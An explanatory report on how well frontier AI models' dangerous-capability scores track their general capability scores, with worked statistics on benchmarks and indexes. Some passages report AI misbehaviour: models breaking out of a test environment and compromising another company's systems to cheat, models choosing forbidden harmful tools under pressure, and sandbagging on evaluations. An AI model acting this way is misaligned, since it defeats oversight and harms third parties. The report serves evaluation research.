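# The correlation between dangerous capabilities and general capabilities in frontier AI models

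## What is being compared, and why it matters

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little help. Developers and outside researchers test them in two largely separate ways. Most published results come from general benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Fewer tests measure abilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a pathogen. Models that score higher on general benchmarks usually score higher on these tests too.

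If that pattern were reliable, it would save a good deal of work. General benchmarks run automatically, cost little, and have published results for nearly every notable model. Tests of dangerous skills need experts to write and grade them, sometimes human volunteers, and some secrecy, because a good question about weapons is itself a small hazard. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a guide from an association of AI developers, allows days for a comparison based mostly on automated benchmarks. For a model near a level of concern, it allows anything from a few days to a couple of weeks for targeted tests with expert review. Full simulations of a threat take so many resources that developers may not manage one for every model, so the guide suggests running them periodically. The results of dangerous-capability tests are also hard to combine. According to *FUSE*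 (2026), a proposal for a common testing framework, existing tests are specific to one vendor, limited to one capability, or reported in forms that can't be merged into a single profile.

To some extent, developers already use general scores in place of dangerous-capability scores. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers who typically exempt a model from dangerous-capability assessment when they expect it to stay well below the frontier on broad indicators, such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. This exemption depends on general and dangerous capabilities being correlated, because general benchmarks contain very few questions that test dangerous capabilities directly. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) sorted the questions in a group of existing benchmarks by thirteen capabilities drawn from the EU's code of practice for AI developers. It found 31 questions on offensive cyber skills,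 17 on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) capabilities, and none on self-replication.

The practical questions are whether models' scores on dangerous and general capabilities are correlated, what explains any correlation, and whether it is strong enough for developers or regulators to rely on.

### General capability and dangerous capability

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines capabilities as the tasks a system can perform, and how competently it can perform them, in specific conditions. The conditions matter because the same model can do much better with good tools and a large computing budget than without them.

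General capability is a model's broad competence across many unrelated tasks. Researchers measure it indirectly, by testing the model on many broad benchmarks and summarising the results in one number, its general capability score. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, is a prominent example.

A dangerous capability is an ability that could contribute to severe harm if someone misused it, or if a model exercised it without authorisation. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, offers a stricter standard, under which a skill becomes dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. By this standard, fluent writing in forty languages is not yet a dangerous capability for a propagandist whose constraint is the lack of an audience.

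Neither definition picks out skills that only attackers want. An engineer repairing a flaw in a program and an intruder exploiting it both have to find it first. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) asks developers to weigh the benefits to defenders as well, on the grounds that many cyber capabilities are inherently dual-use. The same ability can be both "dangerous" and "general", since the first term refers to its uses and the second to its breadth.

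### Propensity, safeguards and risk

A dangerous-capability score measures what a model can do under test. Propensity is what the model tends to do when it has the chance, and a model can be dangerous in one respect but not the other. An obedient model may help a criminal very competently, while a badly behaved one may lack the skill to do much damage. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cyber test had broken out of their isolated environment and compromised the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. As CSIS observes, the episode combined high capability with misalignment. OpenAI could have used a capability score to learn that its models were able to break in, but not to predict whether they would do so.

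In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) tried to measure propensity separately from skill. They gave twelve models simulated tools in cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation (a model's copying or sustaining itself without permission). Each scenario offered a safe tool and a harmful one, and the instructions forbade the harmful one and explained its consequences. Either tool could supposedly complete the task, but the researchers made the safe one return an error every time, then sent up to twelve messages that put increasing pressure on the model by citing deadlines, money or its own replacement. The propensity score is the share of scenarios in which the model used the harmful tool. OpenAI's o3 scored 10.5% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.0%, although both were strong models at the time.

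General ability, measured by LMArena Elo (a rating built from users' votes between pairs of chatbot answers), had a correlation of only about 0.10 with propensity across the twelve models. The paper contradicts itself about the direction of this relation, but with so few models, a correlation this close to zero cannot establish a relation in either direction.

This result does not extend to every test with "safety" in its name. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined R-Judge, a benchmark in which models classify records of AI agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. Across twenty models, balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy on the unsafe records and accuracy on the safe ones, had a correlation of 0.71 with scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Specificity, which measures accuracy on the safe records only, had a correlation of 0.16. Spotting danger in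 a long record depends partly on skill, so scores on such a test will correlate with general capability even if good conduct does not.

Developers add safeguards to a model by training it to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, or restricting who may use it. A deployed product may therefore help an attacker far less than the model inside it could. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, reports on capabilities and safeguards separately on its public dashboard. It builds its Bio Capabilities Index by the same method as the ECI and uses different tests to track how effective biological safeguards are. This separation is sensible because safeguards can fail or disappear while the ability remains. For example, anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public, can retrain it to stop refusing.

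Risk is broader than any of these. Bengio and colleagues define it as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm, and both depend on people as well as on models. Here the useful quantity is uplift: how much better people do a harmful task, or a safe stand-in for it, with a model than without it. The Frontier Model Forum suggests combining measured uplift with the number of potential actors, their likelihood of pursuing harmful goals and their chance of success in real conditions. In a simple form this gives:

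extra expected harm = N × p × (s₁ − s₀) × H

The extra harm a model causes in a year can be estimated as N × p × (s₁ − s₀) × H, where N is the number of people in a position to try, p is the share who try in a given year, s₁ and s₀ are their chances of success with and without the model, and H is the harm from one success. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10,000 people could try and one of them does each year. If the model raises the chance of success from 1% to 3%, it adds 0.02 successes a year. Better defences that halve both chances would halve that addition, and ten times as many attackers would multiply it by ten, even though the model and its test scores stay the same. The formula is too simple, since a helpful model may also lead more people to try.

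CSIS makes a similar point using the metaphor of ladders and gates. The gate is the point at which a given harm becomes feasible for a given actor. The ladder is the expertise, money, materials and staff the actor already has, and a model adds rungs to it. A clear explanation of uranium enrichment still leaves someone with no centrifuges or fissile material far below the gate, but a state with a civilian nuclear industry may already be close enough for the same explanation to matter.

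### Kinds of test, from knowledge questions to human trials

Evaluators cannot test the harmful outcome itself because doing so would be unacceptable, so every dangerous-capability test is a proxy that measures something else in its place. Some proxies are much closer to the harmful outcome than others. The table lists them from most remote to closest, with a harmless example of each form.

| Kind of test | Harmless example | What still separates it from real harm |
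|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge | Which of four enzymes copies DNA? | Recognising an answer is easier than using it |
| Troubleshooting question | A DNA-copying reaction produced nothing; which step probably failed? | Someone must still carry out the repair by hand |
| Single hacking puzzle | Find a line of text behind a faulty login on a practice website | The puzzle's author planted the flaw, and a real attack has many steps |
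| Cyber range | Take control of a fictional company's simulated network | The network is simpler than most real ones, and usually no staff defend it |
| Trial with human participants | Two groups of novices grow harmless bacteria, one with a model's help and one with web search alone | The organisers supply the laboratory, the materials and the goal |

A standard multiple-choice example is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which has questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that border on hazardous knowledge. These tests are cheap to run, but they become less informative over time. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that researchers no longer learn anything new about models from many biology benchmark tasks, and that recent gains were concentrated in the difficult tasks. Troubleshooting questions require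 more judgement than recall questions do, but models have outperformed people on these too. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests frontier models, found that they surpassed PhD-level experts at laboratory troubleshooting and at writing experimental protocols.

Security professionals train on hacking puzzles called capture-the-flag exercises, so evaluators can measure models against human experience. AISI grades its cyber tasks by the experience a person would typically need. Models progressed from apprentice tasks (under a year of experience) in 2023 to their first expert tasks (ten years or more) in 2025. But a puzzle isolates one skill, and an intruder has to combine many while keeping track of what has already failed.

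Cyber ranges are simulated networks in which evaluators can safely run an attack of many steps. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the hardest range the institute has used, a company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models in the title solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the range took five months to build. Models solved it the first time the institute used it. A cheaper proxy would appeal to anyone who has to pay for such a range.

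Even this test was much less demanding than an attack on a real company. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but no security team watching them, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Help Net Security reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the design, warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today.

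Trials with human participants measure uplift directly, but their results can depend heavily on whether they test planning or execution. CSIS summarises one study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. A separate trial with 153 participants in a real laboratory found no significant effect from mid-2025 models on whether participants completed a multi-stage procedure. A general benchmark is much more like writing a protocol than carrying one out by hand.

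The order in the table is only a rough guide when comparing different fields. A cyber range is software, like the systems it imitates, so a model that succeeds there has done something very close to a real attack. Even an expert written answer about biology leaves all the physical work undone. Two tests with the same format, or even the same percentage score, may therefore differ considerably in how close success is to actual harm.

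### Elicitation and refusals

Elicitation is the effort evaluators make to bring out a model's full ability, through better prompts, suitable tools, more computing time, repeated attempts, and the removal of refusals. Too little elicitation produces a low score that looks like a lack of skill. The Frontier Model Forum advises evaluators to match the effort a realistic adversary would make and to leave a margin for improvement, because users often find better prompts and tools within months of a model's release. The margin can be hard to judge. AISI called its Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post.

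Refusals distort comparisons between dangerous and general capability scores because they lower only the dangerous capability scores. For example, two models might each know 80 of the 100 answers on a test of hazardous knowledge. One answers every question and scores 80. The other refuses half of the questions, including 40 it could have answered correctly, and scores 40. On a general benchmark, where neither has any reason to refuse, they would score the same. A researcher comparing the public versions of these models would see a 40-point difference in dangerous capability, although the models differ only in their training to refuse.

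For this reason, some developers keep a low-refusal version of a model for testing only, sometimes with extra training in the skills of concern. AISI ran Zero Energy with the models' cyber safeguards disabled. The Frontier Model Forum justifies the practice by noting that even attackers with few resources can get past refusals with jailbreaks (prompts that defeat safety training) or a little retraining. A score from such a version is a poor guide to how the public product will respond to a stranger, but it is the right score to compare with a general benchmark because both measure ability.

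Even with refusals removed, a model may underperform on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use. If a model held back only on tests that seemed to measure dangerous capabilities, its dangerous-capability score would fall while its general score stayed high, and the gap would look like a real lack of skill.

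## How many benchmarks become one general capability score

No single benchmark measures general capability. Each covers a few subjects over a limited range of difficulty, and most models have been tested on only some of them. Averaging the available scores would be misleading, because a weak model tested only on easy benchmarks could score higher than a strong model tested only on hard ones. Researchers commonly use two better methods. Principal component analysis finds the weighted combination of benchmark scores that varies most across models, and item response theory estimates each model's ability together with each test's difficulty.

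### Principal component analysis

Suppose that four models have all taken the same three benchmarks, with these invented results:

| Model | Knowledge | Mathematics | Coding | General score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 10% | 30% | −1.72 |
| B | 50% | 30% | 20% | −1.12 |
| C | 70% | 20% | 50% | 0.47 |
| D | 80% | 60% | 60% | 2.37 |

The researcher first standardises each column by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. The knowledge scores average 60% and have a standard deviation of 15.8 points, so model D's 80% becomes 1.265. Without this step, benchmarks with more widely spread scores would count for more.

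The next step is to find the direction in which the models' scores vary most. Each model is a point in a space with one axis per benchmark, and if scores rise together, the points form a long, thin cloud. The first principal component is the line along the length of that cloud. It is defined by one weight per benchmark, chosen to give the models' weighted totals the greatest variance, with the squares of the weights adding up to one. Here the weights are 0.615 for knowledge, 0.537 for mathematics and 0.578 for coding.

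Each model's general score is the weighted total of its standardised scores, called its projection onto the component. For model D this is 0.615 × 1.265 + 0.537 × 1.604 + 0.578 × 1.265, or 2.37. All three weights are positive and similar in size, so the score behaves much like an ordinary average. If models good at mathematics had been bad at coding, those two weights could have had opposite signs, and the component would have described a specialism.

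Researchers usually report the share of the total variance that a component accounts for. Each standardised benchmark has a variance of one, so the total for the three benchmarks in this table is three. The general scores have a variance of 2.51, or 84% of the total. This share is also the average squared correlation between the benchmarks and the general score, so its square root, 0.91, is a typical benchmark's correlation with the general score.

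This literature uses both the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line, and the Spearman or rank correlation, which compares only the order of the models. Knowledge and mathematics scores put models B and C in opposite orders, and have a Pearson correlation of 0.76 and a rank correlation of 0.80. Rank correlations are often safer with AI benchmarks because strong models get similar scores on a nearly saturated benchmark, which makes the relationship less linear but may not change their order.

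### Item response theory and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Principal component analysis needs a complete table, and real tables of benchmark results are mostly empty. Item response theory can do without the missing entries. Educational testers developed it to compare students who had sat different exams, and Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, adapted the idea to AI models. Their work became the ECI. Its central formula is:

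expected score of model m on benchmark b = σ(αb × (Cm − Db))

Cm is the model's capability, Db the benchmark's difficulty and αb the benchmark's slope. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope reflects how much the tasks within a benchmark vary in difficulty. If the tasks are about equally hard, the slope is steep, so a small gain in capability takes a model from failing most of them to passing most.

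Suppose one benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.2, and a harder one has a difficulty of 155 and a slope of 0.1. Model X has taken only the easier benchmark and scored 73%. Inverting the formula gives 140 + ln(0.73/0.27)/0.2, a capability of about 145. Model Y has taken only the harder one and scored 40%, which gives 155 + ln(0.40/0.60)/0.1, or about 151. Y is therefore more capable, even though it scored a much lower percentage and the two models took different tests. The formula also predicts that X would score about 27% on the harder benchmark.

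Researchers have to estimate the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes along with the models' capabilities, using models that have been tested on several of the benchmarks. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the possible pairs of model and benchmark had no score. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. Their fitting program started with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusted them all to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values.

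This procedure doesn't determine the scale's zero point or unit. Adding ten to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues set both by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The public ECI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI explains that a single score means nothing on its own, but the scale is linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should represent as large an improvement as a rise from 140 to 150.

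Since the paper, the index has changed to combine item response theory with Bayesian modelling, which carries uncertainty in the data through to the scores, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. It now covers 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and a model still needs results on at least four of them to receive a score. Epoch refits the whole collection as new results arrive, so a model's ECI can change slightly even when nobody has tested it again.

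A table that Epoch AI published with an earlier version of the index illustrates what the scores mean. The original GPT-4, with an index score of 125.7, scored 92% on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME (competition problems). GPT-5 with medium reasoning effort, with an index score of 150.0, scored 87% on OTIS Mock AIME and 25% on FrontierMath, which is harder still. Each of these tests separates models over only part of the capability range, and the index combines tests to compare models over a wider range.

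The same table lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 138.1 in one setting and at 142.5 in another that allows many reasoning tokens. General capability scores, like dangerous-capability scores, depend on elicitation, so comparing the two makes sense only if the model was elicited similarly for both.

The ECI departs from textbook item response theory by using a model's overall percentage on each benchmark instead of its answer to every question, because many benchmarks publish nothing more detailed. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would therefore roughly double its weight, even though the underlying answers would be the same. The choice of benchmarks therefore influences what "general" means, and they think their set probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

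Developers' choices can also bias the index. Some report only flattering results, which Epoch tries to offset with its own tests and independent leaderboards. Some also optimise for well-known benchmarks, so the index may overestimate their models. Epoch sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. A highly specialised model, on the other hand, may receive a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field. This could be serious for dangerous capabilities, since a model built for biology or for finding software flaws might get an unremarkable score.

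### How well one number fits

If one number described a model completely, the formula would predict each of its benchmark scores almost exactly. The residual is the difference between the actual score and the predicted one. In Epoch's table, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its largest reasoning allowance and GPT-5 nano with medium reasoning both have an ECI of 139.2, but on the competition mathematics problems the Claude model scored 58% and GPT-5 nano 74%.

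Ho and colleagues found that such gaps were modest on the whole. The average R², the share of variation in scores that the predictions account for, was 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 results and 0.81 on those with more than 40. Some of the exceptions had a clear pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, where models work out locations from images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that the developers optimised for different things.

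The capability estimates were also compared with time horizons, which had not been used to build the scale. A time horizon, as the evaluation organisation METR measures it, is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. The estimates predicted the logarithm of the time horizon with an R² of 0.85, compared with 0.75 for GPQA alone and a median of 0.62 for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. The combined score was thus a better guide to a new kind of test than a typical single benchmark, but the new test consisted of software tasks, and coding was already well represented in the index.

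A simpler check is to correlate the benchmarks with each other. Epoch AI did this for 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. (The detailed analysis on the same page gives the number of benchmarks as 15 and swaps the last two values, presumably by mistake.) The ECI had a median correlation of 0.90 with these benchmarks, partly because each of them is an input to the index. The lowest correlation with the index was 0.46, so even a benchmark that helps determine the general score may follow it only loosely.

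Some pairs of benchmarks had only five models in common. Benchmarks with results from many years tend to agree with each other more than benchmarks that cover only recent models, because a model from 2019 will score below one from 2025 on almost any test.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) found a weaker common pattern in a principal component analysis of Epoch's data. The analysis covered benchmarks created from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores, and filled in each missing score from the five most similar cases. The first component accounted for about half the variance. Its main weights were all positive, ranging from 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath to 0.30 for a version of GPQA, so it was plainly a general component.

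Half is lower than the correlations would suggest. If every pair among 17 benchmarks had a correlation of 0.73, the first component would account for about 75% of the variance. The two analyses used different benchmarks and models, and the correlations came only from benchmarks with enough models in common, some of which covered a long period. Either figure supports a strong general factor, but its size clearly depends on which results are included. A regulator who read that general capability "explains" some percentage of performance would need to know which tests and models were used to calculate it.

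The second component was much smaller. The analyst compared its size with that of components from random data arranged in the same way, and called it "borderline significant"; the remaining components looked like noise. The second component had positive weights for tests of computer use and office work, and negative weights for tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, and GPT-5 and several other OpenAI models were at the opposite end. The "Claudiness" in the title refers to this profile of being strong at carrying out tasks and relatively weak at vision and very hard mathematics.

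In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined the same issue at the level of individual questions, using more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking based on six benchmarks. They compared six possible structures. In one, a single general ability explained everything the benchmarks had in common. In another, each benchmark measured a separate, unrelated ability. The structure that performed best overall combined a general factor with a separate factor for each benchmark. Its average error on answers held back from the fitting was the lowest, at 0.21, compared with 0.23 for the general factor alone and 0.22 for six unrelated abilities. These margins are small, but the combined structure also reproduced the correlations between questions better than six unrelated abilities could.

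The leaderboard contains fewer independent models than its size suggests, because many entries are retrained, merged or compressed versions of a few base models. Hardy and colleagues warn that treating these entries as independent makes estimates look too precise and biases them towards the dominant families. Smaller studies have the same problem when several of their models come from one developer.

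### One ability or many

*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two worlds that could each produce a strong general component in benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises it improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, each of which needs its own work. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers work on all of the abilities at once.

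AlphaGo played Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Early large language models, by contrast, learned to predict the next word in lightly filtered web text, and then beat specialised systems at a series of language tasks that nobody had designed them for.

The second component is weak evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on coding and long tasks, and its models of that period did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. The essay gives more weight to how much developers spend on specialised training material, such as simulated workplaces for particular industries. They would need less of it if a single ability carried over to everything. Even this isn't decisive, because the specialised training might generalise well, and developers could be paying for broad improvements without knowing it.

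The essay proposes separating the explanations by finding a benchmark that measures something unusual, making sure that models have not already seen its questions, and checking whether the scores follow the general component. A close fit would favour a shared ability, since no developer would have trained for the task. But outsiders don't know what the training data contained, so they can't tell which tasks are unusual for a model. The well-known "unusual" tests are also not a fair sample, because benchmarks on which top models do badly attract more attention.

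If the correlation between benchmarks is deep, a developer who improves a model's reasoning for ordinary customers also improves its ability to plan an attack, whether or not anyone wants that. If the correlation is contingent, a dangerous skill would rise only if the developer trained it or something close to it. Dangerous and general capabilities could still be highly correlated today, because developers do train coding and biology, but the correlation would be less reliable. It could weaken if a developer stopped working on a related skill, or a dangerous skill could jump after narrow training while the general score barely moved.

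### Hazardous knowledge and the general score

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) made an early direct measurement of this relation in *Safetywashing*, though they were mainly interested in whether safety benchmarks measure safety. They suspected that many of them measured general capability instead, so that a developer could train a larger model and advertise the result as progress on safety, a practice they called safetywashing. To test this, they correlated a long list of safety benchmarks with a general capability score. The list included WMDP, the multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge.

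The analysis used 26 open-weight chat models and twelve general benchmarks covering common-sense reasoning, school and competition mathematics, medical exam questions, logic and broad academic knowledge. The first principal component of the results explained 70.8% of the variance, and each model's position on that component became its capability score. The scores ran from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen1.5 model, with half a billion parameters, to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. In a separate analysis of 27 base models, which had not yet been trained to act as chatbots, the first component explained 78.3% of the variance.

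Ren and colleagues then calculated the rank correlation between the capability scores and each safety benchmark. They repeated this with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into training a model, in place of the capability score. Where no public figure existed, they estimated compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of words or word fragments in the training data. They could obtain it for 21 of the 26 models. The WMDP results were:

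| WMDP subject | Rank correlation with general score | Rank correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.875 | 0.911 |
| Chemistry | 0.811 | 0.830 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.860 | 0.857 |

The paper reports all six correlations as negative because it treats WMDP as a safety benchmark and reverses the scoring, so a model that answers fewer of the hazardous questions correctly gets a better score. The correlation with accuracy itself is positive, since models with higher general scores answered more of these questions correctly.

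These correlations are high even by the standards of general benchmarks. The twelve capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with each other. GPQA, which wasn't one of the twelve, had a correlation of 0.777 with the capability score, lower than any of the WMDP subjects. The first component explains 70.8% of the variance, which implies that a typical benchmark among the twelve has a correlation of about 0.84 with it (0.84 squared is roughly 0.708). The WMDP subjects fall on either side of that value, so for these models WMDP tracked the capability score about as closely as a typical general benchmark did, even though the component was computed from the twelve benchmarks and not from WMDP.

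This comparison is inexact because a share of variance can be converted to a typical correlation only for Pearson correlations, and the WMDP figures are rank correlations. The mismatch may be small, since the paper's appendix mentions matrices of rank correlations as an intermediate step in the component analysis. In any case, the conclusion doesn't depend on the second decimal place. The differences between the three subjects also mean little, because with only 26 models, a measured correlation of 0.86 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.7 to 0.94.

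Several other tests in the paper produced quite different correlations, so the variety of the models cannot by itself explain these numbers. Resistance to three kinds of jailbreak had correlations between −0.28 and −0.43 with the general score, so stronger models were, if anything, slightly easier to subvert. Two of the three main tests of social bias had weak positive correlations, around 0.3, and the third had a weak negative one. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to repeat the answer a user seems to want, became worse as capability rose. The tests that followed the general score most closely mostly measured whether a model knew or could work out a correct answer, as WMDP does. For instance, a test of ethical knowledge had a correlation of 0.82, while a test of how ethically models behaved in text adventure games had one of −0.50.

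WMDP only partly tests whether benchmark scores reflect one underlying ability or many. Developers had little commercial reason to train models on hazardous questions as such, but the questions lie near the edge of ordinary biology, chemistry and computing, which developers had every reason to cover. Training on more textbooks and code would improve a model's WMDP score whether there is one ability or many, so the close fit between WMDP and general capability doesn't clearly favour a shared ability. The correlations with compute are ambiguous for the same reason, since a larger training budget can both broaden the training material and improve general reasoning.

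The range of models also calls for caution. Eight of the 26 were different sizes of Qwen1.5, and the largest models in the group had hundreds of times as many parameters as the smallest. Predicting that a model with 110 billion parameters will answer more chemistry questions correctly than one with half a billion is much easier than ranking two competing models from the same month.

The models in the group are also old. Llama 3 70B, which had the second-highest capability score, scores 121.8 in Epoch's table, about 28 points below GPT-5. Most of the newer evidence in this section concerns general benchmarks. Epoch's correlations include models as recent as Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, but its benchmark categories are mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", with none for dangerous capabilities. Comparing frontier models requires harder tests than WMDP, and researchers have begun to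 combine such tests into indexes for particular fields.

Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes one way to score a model's capability in a single field. Epoch keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimates the model's capability using only the benchmarks in that field. A model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well at mathematics as a typical model with a general ECI of 160. The five-point gap summarises the model's residuals on the mathematics benchmarks. Epoch requires at least two benchmarks per field and cautions against using these scores to track long-term progress.

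Some indexes cover a single field. SecureBio's Bio Capabilities Index covers biology, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* introduces Cyber-ECI, built from about fifteen cyber benchmarks. A general index and a dangerous-capability index may share some tests. For example, the 38 benchmarks that Ho and colleagues used included Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles. One benchmark among 38 has little influence on the total, but correlating that version of the index with Cybench still means comparing Cybench scores, to a small extent, with themselves.

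## What a correlation across models can and cannot show

Ren and colleagues found correlations of 0.81 to 0.88 between hazardous knowledge and general capability across 26 models. A different group of models, or a noisier test, could have produced a very different correlation even if the link between the two abilities had been the same. An invented data set lets us calculate how large each effect can be.

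Suppose that eight developers release 40 models over four years, and evaluators give each model a general capability score (G) and a dangerous-capability score (D). They standardise both, so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the 40 models. The Pearson correlation between G and D is 0.9. With standardised scores, the correlation is also the slope of the line that best predicts one score from the other:

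predicted D = 0.9 × G

The residual is a model's actual D minus this prediction. For example, a model with a G of 1.0 and a D of 1.4 has a residual of 0.5. The line accounts for 81% of the variance in D (0.9²), which leaves 19% for the residuals, so their standard deviation is √0.19, or 0.44. Even at a correlation of 0.9, the typical prediction error is almost half what it would be if the evaluators ignored general capability.

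### Progress over time

Newer models do better at nearly everything, so G and D could rise together for years even if, among models released in the same month, the ones with high G were no more likely to have high D. Partial correlation removes this shared trend. The researcher predicts each score from the release date (T), subtracts the prediction, and correlates what remains:

partial correlation = (r_GD − r_GT × r_DT) / √((1 − r_GT²) × (1 − r_DT²))

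Here r_GD is the correlation between G and D, and the other two are their correlations with the date. If all three are 0.9, the partial correlation is (0.9 − 0.81)/0.19, or about 0.47. Among models of the same age, general capability would predict dangerous capabilities much less well than the original 0.9 suggests.

The correction depends heavily on how closely the scores follow the release date. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed a public leaderboard's results on twelve benchmarks for 96 model configurations (each a model at one reasoning setting). Release date accounted for about half of the variation in the main general factor, a correlation of about 0.71. If G and D each had that correlation with the date, their partial correlation in the invented data would be 0.80.

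Zhu also removed the date trend from every benchmark and repeated the analysis. The main factor's share of the benchmarks' common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for this drop ran from −5.3 to 32.7 percentage points, so it may be large or may not exist. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, the drop was 24.1 points. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) made a similar correction for model size, using 4,395 models and 19 reasoning tasks. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and some pairs became slightly negatively correlated.

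Controlling for release date may remove part of the link that the researcher wanted to study, so the partial correlation is not the "real" one. Later models have better data, algorithms and training, as Zhu notes, so the date stands in for these improvements, which may raise both general and dangerous capability. The original 0.9 is more relevant to whether models will be more dangerous in two years, while the partial correlation is more relevant to comparing two models from the same month.

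A shared trend can also make forecasts look better than they are. Suppose next year's models have an average D of 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and a forecaster predicts 1.5 for every one of them. The mean squared error is 0.25. The new scores have a mean squared deviation of 2.5 from the old models' average of 0, so the forecast appears to explain 90% of the variation. But it explains none of the variation around the new models' own average, because it doesn't show which new models are more dangerous. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) warns about this problem when researchers use older models to choose benchmarks for predicting newer ones, and recommends measuring variation from the new models' own average.

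### Models of similar strength

Developers and regulators often want to compare only the leading models, which have similar general scores. Suppose that the ten frontier models in the invented set have a third of the full set's spread in G. The slope of 0.9 and the residual variance of 0.19 stay the same, but differences in G now account for much less variance in D: 0.81 × (1/3)², or 0.09. The total variance in D is 0.28, of which general capability accounts for 32%, and the square root of that share gives a correlation of 0.57. In general:

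correlation in the narrow group = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

where r is the correlation in the full group and u is the narrow group's standard deviation in G divided by the full group's. Statisticians call this effect range restriction. The relation between the abilities hasn't changed at all, but there are fewer differences in general capability left to explain differences in danger.

Real benchmarks show the same pattern. *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera and colleagues, 2024) compared more than 40 benchmarks and found that pairs of benchmarks agreed less on models close together in the rankings than on models picked at random. The top three models were almost never the same across benchmarks. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) found that shortened versions of a benchmark agree with the full version mainly about models that are far apart. In a more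 extreme case from *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), raw accuracy on one benchmark correlated at only 0.21 with estimated capability among models of similar ability.

Educational researchers have long known about this problem. Universities can only follow the students they admit, who all did fairly well in the entrance examination, so examination marks often predict later results poorly within that group. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* recounts how the psychologist Cyril Burt criticised the "time-honoured fallacy" of judging an examination by the correlation among admitted students, since the examination was meant to separate them from the students who were rejected. Similarly, a correlation of 0.57 among frontier models would be a bad reason to conclude that general capability scores can't separate frontier models from weak ones.

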